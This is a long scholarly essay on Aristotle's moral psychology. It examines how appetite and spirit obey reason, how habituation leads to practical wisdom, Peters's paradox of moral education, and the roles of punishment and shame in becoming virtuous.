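Hendrik Lorenz, Jessica Moss and Anthony Price think that desire listens to reason in a limited way. On their view, the non-rational desires, appetite and spirit (the desire involved in anger and pride), respond to what someone finds pleasant or painful. Judging that something is bad won't change such a desire unless the person already finds something about it unpleasant. Müller reports that Price lists three ways reason might persuade desire: directing its attention, giving it information, or convincing it with reasons. Price follows Lorenz in ruling out the last.

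Lorenz's account fits Aristotle's list of admonition, reproach and encouragement well. In a passage that Müller quotes, Lorenz says that reason can encourage appetite by turning its attention from an immediate pleasure to a different one, or warn it by pointing to future pain. Reason can also reprimand spirit by drawing attention to something shameful. According to a 2008 review of Lorenz's book *The Brute Within* in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, he thinks that spirit can come to share reason's "evaluative outlook", whereas reason can steer appetite only through pleasure and pain.

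Cagnoli Fiecconi finds support for the role of attention elsewhere in Aristotle. In X.5, Aristotle says that people who love the flute can't follow a conversation once they hear someone playing, because they enjoy the music more. In VII.6, he says that anger mishears reason, like a servant who rushes off before hearing the whole order. On her reading, an angry man might take in that someone has slighted him, but not that the slight isn't worth avenging. If a more vivid stimulus can stop desire from listening, making the right things vivid should help it to listen. Aristotle similarly advises public speakers in the *Rhetoric* to tell inattentive audiences that the subject is important, surprising or pleasant.

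Müller objects that this makes reason's influence a kind of manipulation. A smoker who thinks about lung disease until he no longer wants a cigarette hasn't made his craving obey him. Müller notes that experimental psychologists usually classify this technique as distraction rather than direct self-control.

"Manipulation" seems a little unfair. A man who tells his friend that the milk is sour puts her off drinking it by giving her true and relevant information, and Price's account allows for that. The charge fits better when reason has to add an incentive, as when someone promises herself a film if she skips pudding. But Müller also argues that in both cases desire responds to a pleasant or unpleasant prospect, and would have responded in the same way if reason had given no command, so it seems odd to call the response obedience.

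John Cooper thinks the non-rational part of the soul has its own thoughts about what is good, and that reason changes them by pointing out relevant facts, though desire can't follow an argument. Müller replies that a desire which gives up its view of what is good because of a new fact is recognising a reason, so it is no longer clear why we should call the desire non-rational. Aristotle also says in the *Eudemian Ethics* that belief and appearance are not in the same part of the soul, which is awkward for Cooper if by "thoughts" he means beliefs.

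### Müller's case for reason's authority

On Müller's own reading, a virtuous person's desires follow reason's verdict because it is reason's verdict, though they don't understand the grounds for it. They do so because she has come to love good practical reasoning, and so enjoys deciding well and acting on her decisions. Müller thinks this is true only of virtuous people, and accepts that self-controlled and weak-willed people probably do manage their desires by redirecting their attention. When Aristotle says that desire is naturally such as to obey reason, Müller takes him to mean that we are naturally able to acquire this obedience through habit, just as we are with the virtues.

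Müller starts from Aristotle's comparison of reason to a father. Aristotle makes a similar comparison in III.12, where he says that appetite should live by reason as a child lives by his tutor's orders, and in V.11 he compares reason to a master. A father who can get his son to the table only by offering him sweets doesn't have much authority over him. Müller infers that a virtuous person's reason shouldn't have to offer her desires anything to get them to obey.

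This is a fair point about the image, but Aristotle says in X.9 that children listen to their fathers because they are naturally fond of them and have benefited from them. The fondness fits Müller's view that desire obeys reason out of something like love. Lorenz can appeal to the benefits, since a child who has benefited from her father's advice has already learned to connect it with pleasant results.

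Müller's best evidence is III.11, where Aristotle says that a temperate person wants pleasant things in moderation if they are good for his health and fitness. He wants other pleasures only if they don't interfere with these, aren't contrary to the noble and aren't beyond his means. Müller concludes that the mere thought that a dish is unhealthy or too expensive changes this person's appetite. Expense is a good example because oysters taste the same whether or not he can afford them, and what he can afford may change from month to month. But Aristotle says only which appetites the temperate person has and doesn't explain how they adjust. Lorenz could say that this person has learned to dislike being in debt, and that the price of the oysters reminds him of debt.

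Another argument starts from Aristotle's definition of virtue as a state concerned with choice. Choice comes from deliberation, which is an activity of reason, so it is strange that Aristotle uses it to define the good condition of the part that desires. In a later article, Lorenz answers that virtue of character includes practical wisdom. Müller compares this to defining a tree's trunk as the part that photosynthesises, and then defending the definition by counting the leaves as part of the trunk. He thinks Aristotle's definition makes sense if virtue is the state in which someone's desires incline her to deliberate, decide and follow her decisions. On Moss's simpler explanation, virtue makes choices correct by giving them the right goal. Müller replies that on her view Aristotle should have defined virtue as a state concerned with desire. This objection is reasonable, but definitions this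 short can usually be explained in more than one way.

Müller finds the love of reason in IX.8, where Aristotle says that a good person loves the most authoritative part of himself and obeys it in everything. The verb for "obeys" is again *peithesthai*. A passage in the *Eudemian Ethics* adds that people can love themselves only insofar as their souls have two parts. Müller infers that the desiring part of a virtuous person's soul has something like love for reason. Since this part pursues pleasure, the person must take pleasure in reasoning well.

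It is not obvious how a part of the soul that can't understand reasons could enjoy reasoning. Müller answers that people can become attached by habit to things like truth and coherence. One of his examples is Neoptolemus in Sophocles' *Philoctetes*. Odysseus persuades him to tell a lie, but he finds lying so painful that he can't go through with it. In VII.9 Aristotle says that Neoptolemus acted because of a noble pleasure. This is decent evidence that someone's feelings can be sensitive to truth. It is weaker evidence that feelings can obey reason, because Neoptolemus's feelings were better than his reasoning and led him to abandon what he had decided to do.

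Müller's account of how people come to love reasoning also brings him closer to his opponents. He thinks a learner acts on careful deliberation, finds this more satisfying than acting on impulse, and gradually comes to trust it. Reason would then get its authority from a record of satisfying results. Moss, in a sentence Müller quotes, says that habituation trains the non-rational part "to obey and wait on the rational part". So both think desire can learn to wait for reason, but they disagree about whether reason's verdict is then enough to change what someone wants.

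### A second helping

Suppose a temperate woman has finished a plate of lamb stew at a friend's house and wants more. Her brother tells her that it would be wrong to take it, because two guests are still on their way and the pot is nearly empty. She believes him and stops wanting the stew.

On Lorenz's account, her brother has shifted her attention from the stew to the thought of two hungry people looking into an empty pot. She learned long ago to find that kind of thing unpleasant, so the stew loses its appeal. On Müller's account, the late guests give her a reason to conclude that she shouldn't have any more, and her appetite follows the conclusion. She enjoys eating in the way she has judged to be right, and a second helping would no longer fit that judgment.

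Both explanations work here because the reason her brother gave is also an unpleasant prospect. Their predictions differ if he says only, "Don't have any more, I'll explain later." She trusts him, so she concludes that having more would be wrong. If appetite responds only to what she finds pleasant or painful, his remark gives it very little to respond to. We would then expect her to leave the stew alone but go on wanting it, as a self-controlled person would, whereas Müller would expect her to stop wanting it.

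Aristotle's standard for temperance favours Müller, because a temperate person has no bad appetites to resist. No upbringing could have taught this woman to dislike every helping that might turn out to be wrong. Lorenz could reply that she has learned to dislike wrongdoing in general, perhaps through spirit, which can respond to what is shameful. Then even an unexplained judgement that a helping is wrong would draw her attention to something she finds unpleasant. This reply is plausible, but it concedes most of Müller's position, since her desires would now change whenever she judged something wrong.

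However, Müller's account seems too optimistic about appetite. He allows that a piece of cake may look appealing to a virtuous person at first, but says that once she decides it would be unhealthy, the whole way she perceives it changes. A woman who is still hungry will probably still find the smell of lamb attractive, whatever she has concluded. Perhaps she can like the smell without wanting to eat, but Aristotle doesn't discuss this in I.13.

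Cagnoli Fiecconi's book takes a position between the two. She thinks practical wisdom persuades desire with explanations it can take in and find compelling, and she calls virtue a "listening excellence". The woman's appetite couldn't follow a general argument about what guests owe each other. But she has learned to see some acts as shameful, and "they'll go without" is enough for her to see a second helping that way. This view explains well why we usually give reasons when we ask people to stop doing something. It explains less well the case of the brother who promises to explain later, unless his tone alone makes the helping look shameful.

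### Listening before one can reason

If Lorenz is right, parents have to give a child suitable likes and dislikes before reason can have much influence on her desires. A girl who has never enjoyed playing with the visiting boy won't hand over her truck just because someone says he will be sad. Once she likes his company, her father can appeal to that liking, and years later she can remind herself of it.

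Müller's account also requires parents to train the habit of checking a desire before acting on it. He thinks adults first show a young person how to think about what to do. She then starts to deliberate for herself, perhaps because people admire it or because it is a challenge, and eventually comes to like doing it well. He also mentions Plato's view that children should play games with proper rules because this helps to form their characters. He goes further and says that habituation into virtue can't start unless practical wisdom develops at the same time. This is hard to believe of three-year-olds, and Müller himself says it would be odd to expect desire to obey reason from birth. His claim is more plausible if it applies only once children can deliberate a little, but then it doesn't cover the years before that.

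In those years a child can still act on another person's reasoning. The girl's father works out that the boy should have the truck now, says "his turn", and she lets go. Aristotle takes this kind of obedience for granted in his comparison. Müller adds that following a rule requires some understanding, even when the child doesn't know why anyone should follow it. To play a game, for example, she has to know what counts as a move and notice when she has made a wrong one.

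But a dog can also act on its owner's conclusions. In *Aristotle's Peculiarly Human Psychology*, Cagnoli Fiecconi cites a passage from the *History of Animals* where Aristotle says that some animals learn from people because they can hear the difference between signals. She thinks hearing a word as a symbol requires reason, but that the difference between this and hearing it as a signal is fairly small. When the girl hears "his turn", she may understand that turns alternate, or she may just recognise the sound that means she has to let go. In either case, Aristotle could say she is listening to her father.

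Vigani is right that a part of the soul that can listen must be able to take something in, and this counts against the view that habituation is non-cognitive. It doesn't follow that the learner grasps a reason, because Aristotle uses the example of a father to contrast heeding someone with understanding a proof. Even Müller, who gives reason more direct authority over desire than Lorenz does, denies that reason persuades desire by giving it reasons. I.13 also describes adults, who have reason of their own and largely settled characters, so it provides no evidence about what a four-year-old can understand. Defenders of the intelligent reading need such evidence to show that she uses her judgement when she learns to share.

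The passage causes some difficulty for mechanical readers too. If a virtuous adult's desires can change when her reason reaches a new conclusion, habituation must do more than give her a fixed set of likes and dislikes. A boy whose parents always praised him for clearing his plate may grow up loving to finish his food. If a doctor later tells him to eat less, that training will make it harder for him to want to eat less.

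## Good dispositions without practical wisdom, and how judgement could grow from them

A trained love of clearing one's plate can do harm later in life. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.13, Aristotle makes a similar point about good dispositions in general. He says everyone thinks that people have their characters partly by nature, since some of us are just, brave or inclined to self-control from birth. He calls such a disposition natural virtue, and says that children and wild animals have it too. But he thinks it is plainly harmful without understanding, much as a strong body that moves without sight falls heavily. If a person with natural virtue acquires understanding, her state will still resemble what it was, but it will now be virtue in the strict sense, or full virtue.

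Suppose a ten-year-old boy sees his friend fall through the ice on a pond. He is brave, so he runs out to her, and the ice breaks under him too. A timid boy would have stayed on the bank and shouted, and the adults would have had one child to pull out instead of two. The brave boy wants the right thing enough to risk his life for it, but he doesn't see that ice that broke under one child will probably break under another. Without that insight, his courage makes things worse, much as a strong man who runs in the dark hurts himself more than a weak man who shuffles.

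The boy mostly lacks experience of ice, but people can also misjudge whom to help, or what to help them with. Curren (1999), in *Cultivating the Intellectual and Moral Virtues*, gives the example of loyalty. Loyal people without good judgement are easy to manipulate, and may wrong others for the sake of their friends. A school district in New York State dropped loyalty and patriotism from its list of values to teach after a Vietnam veteran raised such objections. It kept courage and honesty, although, as Curren remarks, one could raise similar objections to them.

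Kindness can do harm for a different reason. James Wallace, in the same collection, describes tender-hearted teachers who can't bring themselves to fail weak students. Many of them know that this is unfair to the better students, so their main problem is a lack of justice rather than ignorance. Aristotle allows for this in VI.13, where he says that someone can have one natural virtue without another, whereas practical wisdom brings all the virtues with it. Curren explains that a person who lacks the feelings belonging to even one virtue will misjudge some situations. A teacher who keenly feels a weak student's disappointment but hardly feels the unfairness to everyone else may eventually decide that the student deserved to pass.

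### Whether a trained learner is better off than a naturally good one

Aristotle mentions only natural virtue and full virtue in this chapter. A girl who has learned to share her truck doesn't fit neatly into either category, because she wasn't born generous and doesn't yet have practical wisdom.

One answer is that she is in much the same condition as a naturally generous child. Curren groups "natural or habituated virtues" together and contrasts both with true virtue, and in Book VII Aristotle says that either kind can teach us the starting points of action. On this view, habituation gives many people the good dispositions that a few have by nature, and all of them are equally blind until they acquire practical wisdom.

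Dunne (1999), in *Virtue, Phronesis and Learning*, thinks that a habituated learner can already tell noble acts from others, because she delights in them *as* noble. For Dunne, cognition is part of character from the beginning and isn't added from outside by practical wisdom. McDowell and Vasiliou would put the learner closer still to full virtue, while Harley's learner, who knows the noble only as what people honour, would be somewhere in between.

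A distinction in VI.13 may help. Aristotle's contemporaries define virtue as a state in accordance with right reason, and he adds that right reason must also be present in that state. When the girl hands over the truck because her father says it's time, she acts in accordance with right reason, but the reason is her father's. A naturally generous child with nobody to guide her won't reliably do even that, and might give the truck to a baby who will choke on its wheels. The guided girl therefore seems to be in a condition between natural and full virtue, though Aristotle doesn't name one.

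On any reading, habituation makes the girl less likely than the naturally generous child to go wrong in familiar situations. She may have memorised what to do, or she may have begun to see what a situation calls for, and we can't tell which until she faces an unfamiliar one. The mechanical and intelligent readings disagree about what she can do then.

### Peters's paradox

Even a child who has only learned habits of acting well is supposed to develop the judgement to see what a situation requires. R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education writing in the 1970s, said that children have to enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". He called the problem of how they do this the paradox of moral education. We want adults who think about their reasons for acting, but we start training them before they can do so, and the training affects what they will later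 enjoy, notice and take for granted.

Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, points out that this is not a logical paradox. He still thinks it creates a difficulty for any broadly Aristotelian account, because Aristotle never explains in detail how habituation could lead someone to think for herself. Peters believed the problem could be solved and, according to Curren (2013) in *Motivational Dimensions of Moral Learning*, thought it was ultimately an empirical question about how children develop.

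Sherman raises the problem against the mechanical reading in particular. If early practice were mere repetition, she says, the passage from childhood to moral maturity would be mysterious. According to Sanderse's *Does Aristotle believe that habituation is only for children?* (2018), she argues that practical wisdom is part of what habituation leads to, so the process must reflect it throughout.

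That inference is too quick. Children get strong bones partly by drinking milk, which is nothing like bone. A mechanical reader can also deny that habituation has to produce reason. Aristotle says in the *Politics* that reasoning naturally develops as children grow, and he opens the *Metaphysics* by saying that all human beings naturally desire to know. The girl could therefore get her likes and dislikes from her father's training, and her reason from growing up. We would then no longer need to explain where her reason comes from, but we would still need to explain why it should influence habits she formed without it.

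Harðarson finds an answer to this in the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Locke thought that to be truly free, we must be able to put off acting on a desire while we think about it, as well as to do what we want. Our conclusion must also change what we want. His drunkard lacks this freedom. He can see that drink is ruining his health and his estate, but at the usual hour he wants his companions and his cup, and he goes to the tavern. Locke believed people learn to govern their desires in this way only through practice. He advised parents to get children used to giving way to other people's reason, because those who have never done so will hardly listen to their own.

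Although Locke isn't interpreting Aristotle, a mechanical reader could borrow his answer. Even a dog can learn to wait for its food. If the girl's father has trained her in the same way not to grab, she will have a moment to think once she is able to. But what she thinks then will depend on what already seems good to her, which her upbringing has also influenced.

### Curren's dilemma

Curren turns this last worry into a dilemma, which he first set out in his 1999 chapter. If the perceptions and feelings we acquire through habituation limit our ability to criticise the morality we grew up with, nobody brought up in a consistent moral system can examine it properly from within, or be sure that it isn't defective. If they don't, critical thinking could weaken the feelings that make us put moral reasons first. People might then become free-riders, who benefit from everyone else's self-restraint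 without showing any themselves.

In an imaginary village, children take turns on the swings, but children from the caravan site have to wait until everyone else has gone home. A village girl whose upbringing limits what she can criticise may never notice that this is unfair, and neither will her neighbours. If her upbringing sets no such limits, she may see that the rule about the caravan site is indefensible, but she may also ask why she should queue at all, when the others queue so reliably that she could push in.

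The dilemma is less severe if an upbringing can make some criticisms difficult without making them impossible. The village girl knows what it is like to wait for a turn and why people take turns, which is most of what she needs to see that the children from the caravan site never get one. Aristotle thought communities could improve on their customs. In *Politics* II.8 he says that people in general seek what is good and not just what their fathers had.

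Julia Annas quotes this remark in her reply, which Curren discusses. She argues that learners need reasons from their teachers to cope with new situations, and that once they can reflect on those reasons, they can think for themselves about them. She suggests that so few people do this because they don't want to lose the comfort and support of the community that raised them. This plausibly explains why moral progress is slow. But a mechanical reader can't use Annas's reply as it stands, because her learner has been hearing and using reasons from the start.

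As a tentative solution, Curren proposes that children practise giving and respecting reasons. A girl brought up this way would think of herself as fair and as someone who cares about the truth. Free-riding would be incompatible with her idea of herself as fair, and her concern for the truth would let her question what her elders taught her. In 1999 Curren called this view more obviously Lockean than Aristotelian, but added that the difference might be more apparent than real. The solution seems right as far as it goes. But a girl who cares about both may one day meet a clever argument for pushing in that she can't answer, and she will then need to care enough about fairness to suspect that the argument is flawed.

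### Starting points first, explanations later

Burnyeat and Harley, who disagree about much else, both think that habituation gives the learner correct starting points, which teaching later explains. Kristjánsson's solution has a similar form. He compares moral learners to novices pushed onto a skating rink, who eventually learn to skate, and says we know from experience that this happens. He adds that children's upbringing gives them more than external training, since they also have affectionate families, suitable friends and the right sort of music. These points are sensible, but nobody in this dispute denies that some children grow up to be wise, and the question is what they must have learned beforehand.

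Dunne compares habituation with Aristotle's account of induction in the *Posterior Analytics*. There, repeated perceptions lead through memory and experience to a general idea. Aristotle compares this to fleeing soldiers who stop and make a stand, one after another, until the whole line has formed again. Dunne thinks character becomes steady in a similar way. The girl takes turns with a truck, then a slide, then a skipping rope, and these separate acts gradually settle into a disposition to act as a fair person would. On this view, practical wisdom remains close to experience. She still has to look at each new situation, because practical wisdom is never a list of principles from which she could deduce what to do.

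A mechanical reader can accept much of this, because Aristotle thinks that perception and memory don't require reason. He could say that as her reason develops, the girl comes to notice what the truck, the slide and the skipping rope had in common. Someone like Corcilius, whose learner perceives things as pleasant or painful and can remember them that way, could therefore give this reply.

Someone who thinks that habituation changes only what the child likes can't explain the growth of judgement this way. If handing over the truck has simply become less disagreeable to her, she has no view about it for a teacher to explain. She can ask why it is fair only if it already seems fair to her, or if she at least has some idea of what her father means when he calls it fair.

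### Reason and desire growing together

According to Vigani, Aristotle scholars widely believe that the rational and non-rational parts of the soul develop together. If so, children begin to reason before their habits are fully formed. The girl learns to wait partly by understanding that the boy has been waiting, and she understands this better because she has had to wait herself.

Dunne finds a similar closeness between thought and desire in VI.2, where Aristotle says that we can call choice either desiring intellect or intellectual desire. But Aristotle is talking about the choices of people who can deliberate. His remarks about children in the *Politics* fit a gradual overlap between thought and desire better than an equal role for both from birth. A baby who wants milk has no view on whose turn it is, a four-year-old may have a simple one, and a ten-year-old can argue for one.

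This is probably the best explanation of how judgement grows, but a mechanical reader can't adopt it. He can agree that reason and desire develop over the same years, as a child's teeth and vocabulary do without either helping the other. The explanation works only if reason and desire do help each other develop. That would mean the girl was already using her reason while she was learning to share, which a mechanical reader denies.

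### Habituation in adults

Peters's image of a courtyard suggests that people leave habit behind when they reach the palace. Sanderse thinks many philosophers of education have made this mistake. Joel Kupperman, for example, thinks good habits are formed in childhood and perhaps early adolescence, and become less useful as people meet less familiar situations. Sherman writes only about how children develop. Sanderse is sympathetic to her account but applies her own complaint to it. If habituation is as reflective as she says, it is a mystery why it should stop when childhood ends.

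Aristotle says that habituation continues into adulthood. In X.9 he says that a good upbringing is not enough, because people must also practise the things they have learned and "confirm them by habit, when they are grown up". A little later he says that a good person needs to go on living by good habits after a good education. The first passage uses the same Greek verb, *ethizesthai*, that he uses in II.1 for what children go through. So unless Aristotle thinks that adults stop using their reason when they practise, habituation as such can't exclude the learner's reason.

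Suppose a newly qualified nurse was brought up to be kind. She tells every frightened patient that everything will be fine, until one says this made him feel completely alone. She decides to sit quietly and let patients talk instead. For weeks she finds the silences almost unbearable, but after a year she no longer wants to fill them. She has judged one of her habits inadequate and replaced it. Her early training didn't prevent this and probably helped, because an unkind nurse might not have cared what the patient said.

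The nurse already had a good character, and Sanderse thinks that self-directed habituation in adulthood is mainly for people like her, who have good habits and want to improve them. Aristotle's remarks support this view over Curzer's focus on people with bad habits to replace, at least where people are working on their own. Aristotle doubts that argument can do much to change long-established habits of character, and he mentions adult habituation in X.9 mainly to show that adults, too, need laws.

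Mechanical readers can accept all this if they limit their claim to early childhood. The nurse uses reason to choose what she will practise, but the practice may still change her desires by repetition alone. The reply does little to solve Peters's problem, however, because it explains how someone with good judgement can revise her habits without explaining how she acquired that judgement.

### Whether the paradox rests on a misreading

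Vigani argues that there is no paradox, because it arises only if we assume that habituation is mindless, includes no teaching, and has turned the child into a bundle of fixed habits before anyone educates her intellect. Since Aristotle has children start lessons by seven, Vigani doubts that their habits will be firm enough by then to prevent critical reflection. Curren largely agrees that Peters had too narrow an idea of habituation. He asks why we should assume that habituated people act "from habit", when habituation might equally have strengthened their discernment.

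This is a good answer to Peters, though seven years is long enough for a child to become thoroughly afraid of dogs or contemptuous of her neighbours. Anyone who thinks habituation is mindless cannot use it. Moss and Carron can use part of it, but they still have to explain how an appearance becomes something the child can reason with.

Curren's dilemma is harder to dismiss as a misreading, and it may be more serious for the intelligent reading than for the mechanical one. If the adults in the village trained the girl's judgement together with her desires, they probably also taught her reasons for keeping the other children off the swings. She may have learned that children from the caravan site break things, and become quick to notice when one does. A girl whose reason developed more independently of her training might see more easily that the rule is absurd, even if the sight of one of those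 children on a swing still made her uneasy for years.

Curren's later paper suggests that the adults should address this by openly accepting that children may see things their elders have missed, and by not threatening to reject them when they do. He thinks Aristotle set an example in I.6 by criticising a theory of the good that his friends had introduced, and by saying that piety requires us to honour truth above our friends. A child could learn to stop asking awkward questions through reward and punishment alone, but to learn to ask good ones she probably needs adults who answer them. The intelligent reading explains this need better.

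## Praise, punishment, law and shame as means of training

Besides answering a child's questions, adults praise her, scold her, punish her, tell her stories and make her feel ashamed. Aristotle discusses these other methods mainly in the last chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (X.9) and the last two books of the *Politics*. If he recommends a method that works only on learners who understand it, that is evidence of what he thinks they understand.

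### Force for some, exhortation for others

Aristotle begins X.9 by saying that argument can encourage a few well-disposed young people but not most others. In Roger Crisp's translation, he says that "the masses naturally obey fear, not shame", and that they avoid wrongdoing because of the penalties and not because it is disgraceful. He adds that feeling seems to yield to force, not argument.

He then reports, apparently with approval, the view that legislators should urge people towards virtue for the sake of the noble, because those with good habits will respond. On this view, legislators should also punish people who disobey, and banish the incurable. A decent man will listen to reason, but a bad man who wants only pleasure needs pain to correct him, like a beast of burden.

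The comparison to a beast of burden comes where Aristotle contrasts people who lack good habits with those whose habits have prepared them to listen. It therefore concerns how a city controls the first group rather than how children acquire good habits, which makes it weaker evidence for the mechanical reading than it seems. Still, Aristotle also wants the law to regulate upbringing, because most young people dislike living temperately, so he must expect some compulsion in childhood too.

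Aristotle thinks the law trains people better than a father does, because a father's commands lack the power to compel. People also resent a man who opposes their impulses, even when he is right, but they don't resent the law for requiring what is decent. A boy may sulk at his father for sending him to bed, but if the law sets a bedtime for every child in the city, he has nobody in particular to be angry with. Aristotle complains that Sparta is almost the only city whose legislator has attended to upbringing. Elsewhere each man lives as he likes and rules his own wife and children, like Homer's Cyclopes.

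He also calls law a rational account (*logos*) that comes from a kind of practical wisdom. A citizen can follow a wise law without knowing why it is wise, just as the girl can hand over her truck because her father has worked out that it is time.

### Praise, blame and the voluntary

In III.1 Aristotle says that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, and that legislators need to know which acts are voluntary to assign honours and punishments. In III.5 he adds that legislators use punishment to restrain people and honours to encourage them. He says that nobody encourages us to do what isn't up to us, since it would be pointless to persuade someone not to feel hot or hungry.

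This suggests that praise and blame work by some sort of persuasion, which seems to favour the intelligent reading. But Aristotle says that children and animals also act voluntarily, though they don't make choices in his sense, which requires deliberation. So when a father praises his three-year-old for waiting, that doesn't show that she can deliberate about whether to wait.

### What a penalty can do

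Suppose the girl snatches her truck back while the boy is still playing with it, and her father puts it on a high shelf for the rest of the afternoon. This may deter her, so that next time she doesn't snatch the truck because she expects to lose it, though she wants to as much as ever. Or she may come to associate snatching with pain, so that it starts to feel unpleasant in itself. Or she may learn from the punishment that snatching was wrong, when she had assumed it was fine because the truck was hers.

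These effects would lead to different behaviour. A girl who is only afraid of losing the truck will snatch it when her father is out. A girl who has come to find snatching unpleasant will hold back even then, but she could easily come to find the wrong thing unpleasant, such as the truck or the boy. A girl who has learned that snatching was wrong may also stop snatching other things, and she will probably protest if her father punishes her for something she didn't do.

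Corcilius's account requires penalties that attach pain to acts, and so does Moss's, on which painful memories would make snatching look bad. Neither requires the girl to think she did wrong. On Curzer's account, deterrence has to get her started. For Burnyeat and Harley, the penalty has to teach her either that snatching is unjust or that people find it disgraceful. Sherman would also want her to learn what was wrong with it, and someone would have to tell her that, because she can't learn it just from seeing the truck put on a shelf.

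Aristotle seems to have more than one of these effects in mind. His comparisons with medicine and beasts of burden fit deterrence or the attaching of pain. But in III.5 he mentions a double penalty for people who do wrong while drunk, because they could have avoided getting drunk. If a court fines a man a week after he was drunk, the pain comes much too late to make him dislike wine, so the fine can change his drinking only if he understands what it is for.

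*Politics* VII.17 gives the best example of a mixture. If a boy too young for the common meals says or does something indecent, Aristotle wants the city to punish him with dishonour and a beating. An older youth should get only dishonour, of a kind unfit for a free man. Unlike a beating, dishonour hurts only someone who realises that other people think less of him and minds it.

### Pain, pleasure and shame as motives

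On Curzer's account, several kinds of pain drive learners towards virtue, a role Burnyeat gives to pleasure. Learners start out among the many, who behave well only to avoid punishment. If a learner internalizes the punishments, he begins to feel bad about wrongdoing itself and to want to act well for its own sake, though he often doesn't know how. He learns this through shame, when someone shows him that what he did was wrong. He is now weak-willed. Regret over his actions makes him more reliable, and regret over his feelings gradually improves those too. Only then can he benefit from learning why virtuous acts are virtuous.

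Curzer admits that this sequence is somewhat speculative, but part of it has good support. In VII.8, Aristotle says that a self-indulgent person is incurable because he has no regrets, whereas a weak-willed person has regrets and can be cured. The support for the first step is much weaker. Someone who has internalised his punishments may want only to stop feeling bad, and Aristotle doesn't say in X.9 that penalties ever teach the many to love what is noble. Curzer complains that Burnyeat can't explain how practice makes virtuous acts enjoyable, but his own account has a similar gap.

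According to a review of Curzer's 2012 book in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2013), he thinks that virtuous activity is typically painful overall, even for virtuous people, unless it succeeds. This makes the gap matter more, because virtuous people must then care enough about acting well to endure a good deal of pain, and it is hard to see how fear of a different pain could have taught them to care that much.

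Vigani objects that Curzer conflates punishment and shame, which Aristotle treats as different motives. In X.9, fear of penalties moves the many, while people with good habits respond to appeals to the noble. She concludes that habituation works through a sense of shame, not punishment. She thinks parents rarely need threats, because small children imitate the people they love and want to belong with them. A girl who forgets to thank her aunt may be ashamed because she thinks of herself as someone who says thank you, and she can be proud when she remembers. Aristotle says little about pride in this context. Vigani cites Moss's suggestion that he had no word for the feeling because the available Greek words implied excess.

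Vigani is right that the motives differ, but Curzer thinks that one grows out of the other, not that they are the same. It is also hard to believe that Aristotle kept punishment out of habituation altogether, given the boy who is both dishonoured and beaten.

A better objection to Curzer is that pain alone doesn't produce shame. If a dog growls at the girl whenever she picks up a stick, she will become afraid of picking up sticks, but she won't be ashamed of it. A scolding can shame her only if she cares what the person scolding her thinks. Punishment is unlikely to make her care. Aristotle's remark in X.9 that children are naturally fond of their fathers suggests that affection is more likely to.

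### Why Aristotle denies that shame is a virtue

Aristotle gives two arguments in IV.9 that shame is not a virtue. Raymond, in *Shame and Virtue in Aristotle*, finds both unpersuasive as they stand and tries to improve them.

Aristotle argues that shame isn't a virtue, partly because it is more like a feeling than a state, as blushing shows. Raymond objects that the Greek word, *aidōs*, can also mean a lasting sense of shame rather than a single episode. In II.7 Aristotle praises people with a proper sense of shame, placing them between the bashful, who are ashamed of everything, and the shameless, who are ashamed of nothing. Raymond finds a better version of the argument in the *Eudemian Ethics*, which says that dispositions of this sort don't involve decision. A brave person shows her courage by what she decides to do, whereas people show their sense of shame mainly by what they feel. Raymond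 still has doubts about this version, because someone can deliberate about how to avoid disgrace and then act on her conclusion.

Aristotle's other argument is that shame suits only the young, because they live by their feelings and make many mistakes, and shame holds them back. Nobody would praise an older person for being prone to shame, because he shouldn't be doing anything shameful. The commentator C. C. W. Taylor objects that this argument covers only shame about the past, and that a good person may also refuse to do something because she would be ashamed to do it. Raymond replies that the shame that holds young people back is already about the future. He says a virtuous person avoids a shameful act because it is shameful, not because she fears disrepute.

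The difference matters when these motives conflict. Raymond looks at two passages of the *Iliad* that Aristotle quotes from in III.8. In the first, Zeus hurls a thunderbolt in front of Diomedes's chariot, and old Nestor advises him to retreat. Diomedes agrees that the advice is sound, but he can't bear the thought of Hector boasting that he ran away. He eventually retreats despite his shame. In the second, Hector stands alone outside Troy while his parents beg him to come inside. He has already ignored Polydamas's advice to withdraw the army, and the Trojans have suffered terrible losses as a result. He would rather face Achilles than hear Polydamas reproach him. Achilles kills him, and Troy loses its best defender.

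Shame can stop a young person with bad desires from acting on them, but it can also lead a mostly good man to do something disastrous. That explains why Aristotle would want learners to have a sense of shame and adults to rely on something better.

Raymond nevertheless concludes that Aristotle should have counted a sense of shame as a virtue. He draws on the ancient commentator Alexander of Aphrodisias, who observed that he and his contemporaries were no longer young and still often felt ashamed. Good people can be slandered, and since Aristotle considers honour a genuine good, they have reason to protect their reputations. The correction is sensible, but it concerns people who are already virtuous and doesn't show how shame could help anyone become virtuous.

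### Whether shame is only about reputation

Jimenez tries to show this in *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good*. Shame makes a learner think about what her acts reveal about her, not just what she gets out of them. It also makes her more willing to listen to criticism, and draws her away from what is merely pleasant or useful towards what other people respect. Jimenez thinks the learner already cares somewhat about the noble but doesn't know well enough what it is, so she relies on praise and blame to find out. By avoiding what is shameful, she gets better at recognising noble acts and begins to enjoy them.

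Jimenez argues that learners want to deserve respect as well as receive it, in reply to the worry that a child who fears disrepute will only learn to look good. Suppose the girl's aunt praises her for tidying up the toys, when her brother did it. She will be delighted if she cares only about her reputation, but if she wants to deserve the praise, she will be embarrassed and may even own up. The same child might well be delighted at four and embarrassed at eight.

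Aristotle's other remarks on shame give Jimenez some support. As Raymond points out, Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that people feel shame before those they respect, including the practically wise, whose opinions they take to be true. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, he says that someone with a proper sense of shame cares what decent-seeming people think, not what everyone thinks. Raymond also notes that Nestor comforts Diomedes by saying that the Trojans won't believe Hector, because Diomedes has killed so many of them, rather than by promising that Hector will keep quiet. This would be poor comfort to someone who didn't care whether he was really a coward, though Nestor doesn't tell Diomedes to ignore the Trojans' opinion either.

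Shame of this kind involves more than a wish to look good, but it still depends on an audience. A reviewer of *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* objects that Jimenez's account explains only how the learner comes to want honour. In X.9 Aristotle says that people who respond to shame love the noble, but he doesn't say that shame made them love it, so the love may have come first. Another reviewer of the book, in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, asks how a baby could have any grasp of the noble, since perception at first gives her only pleasure and pain.

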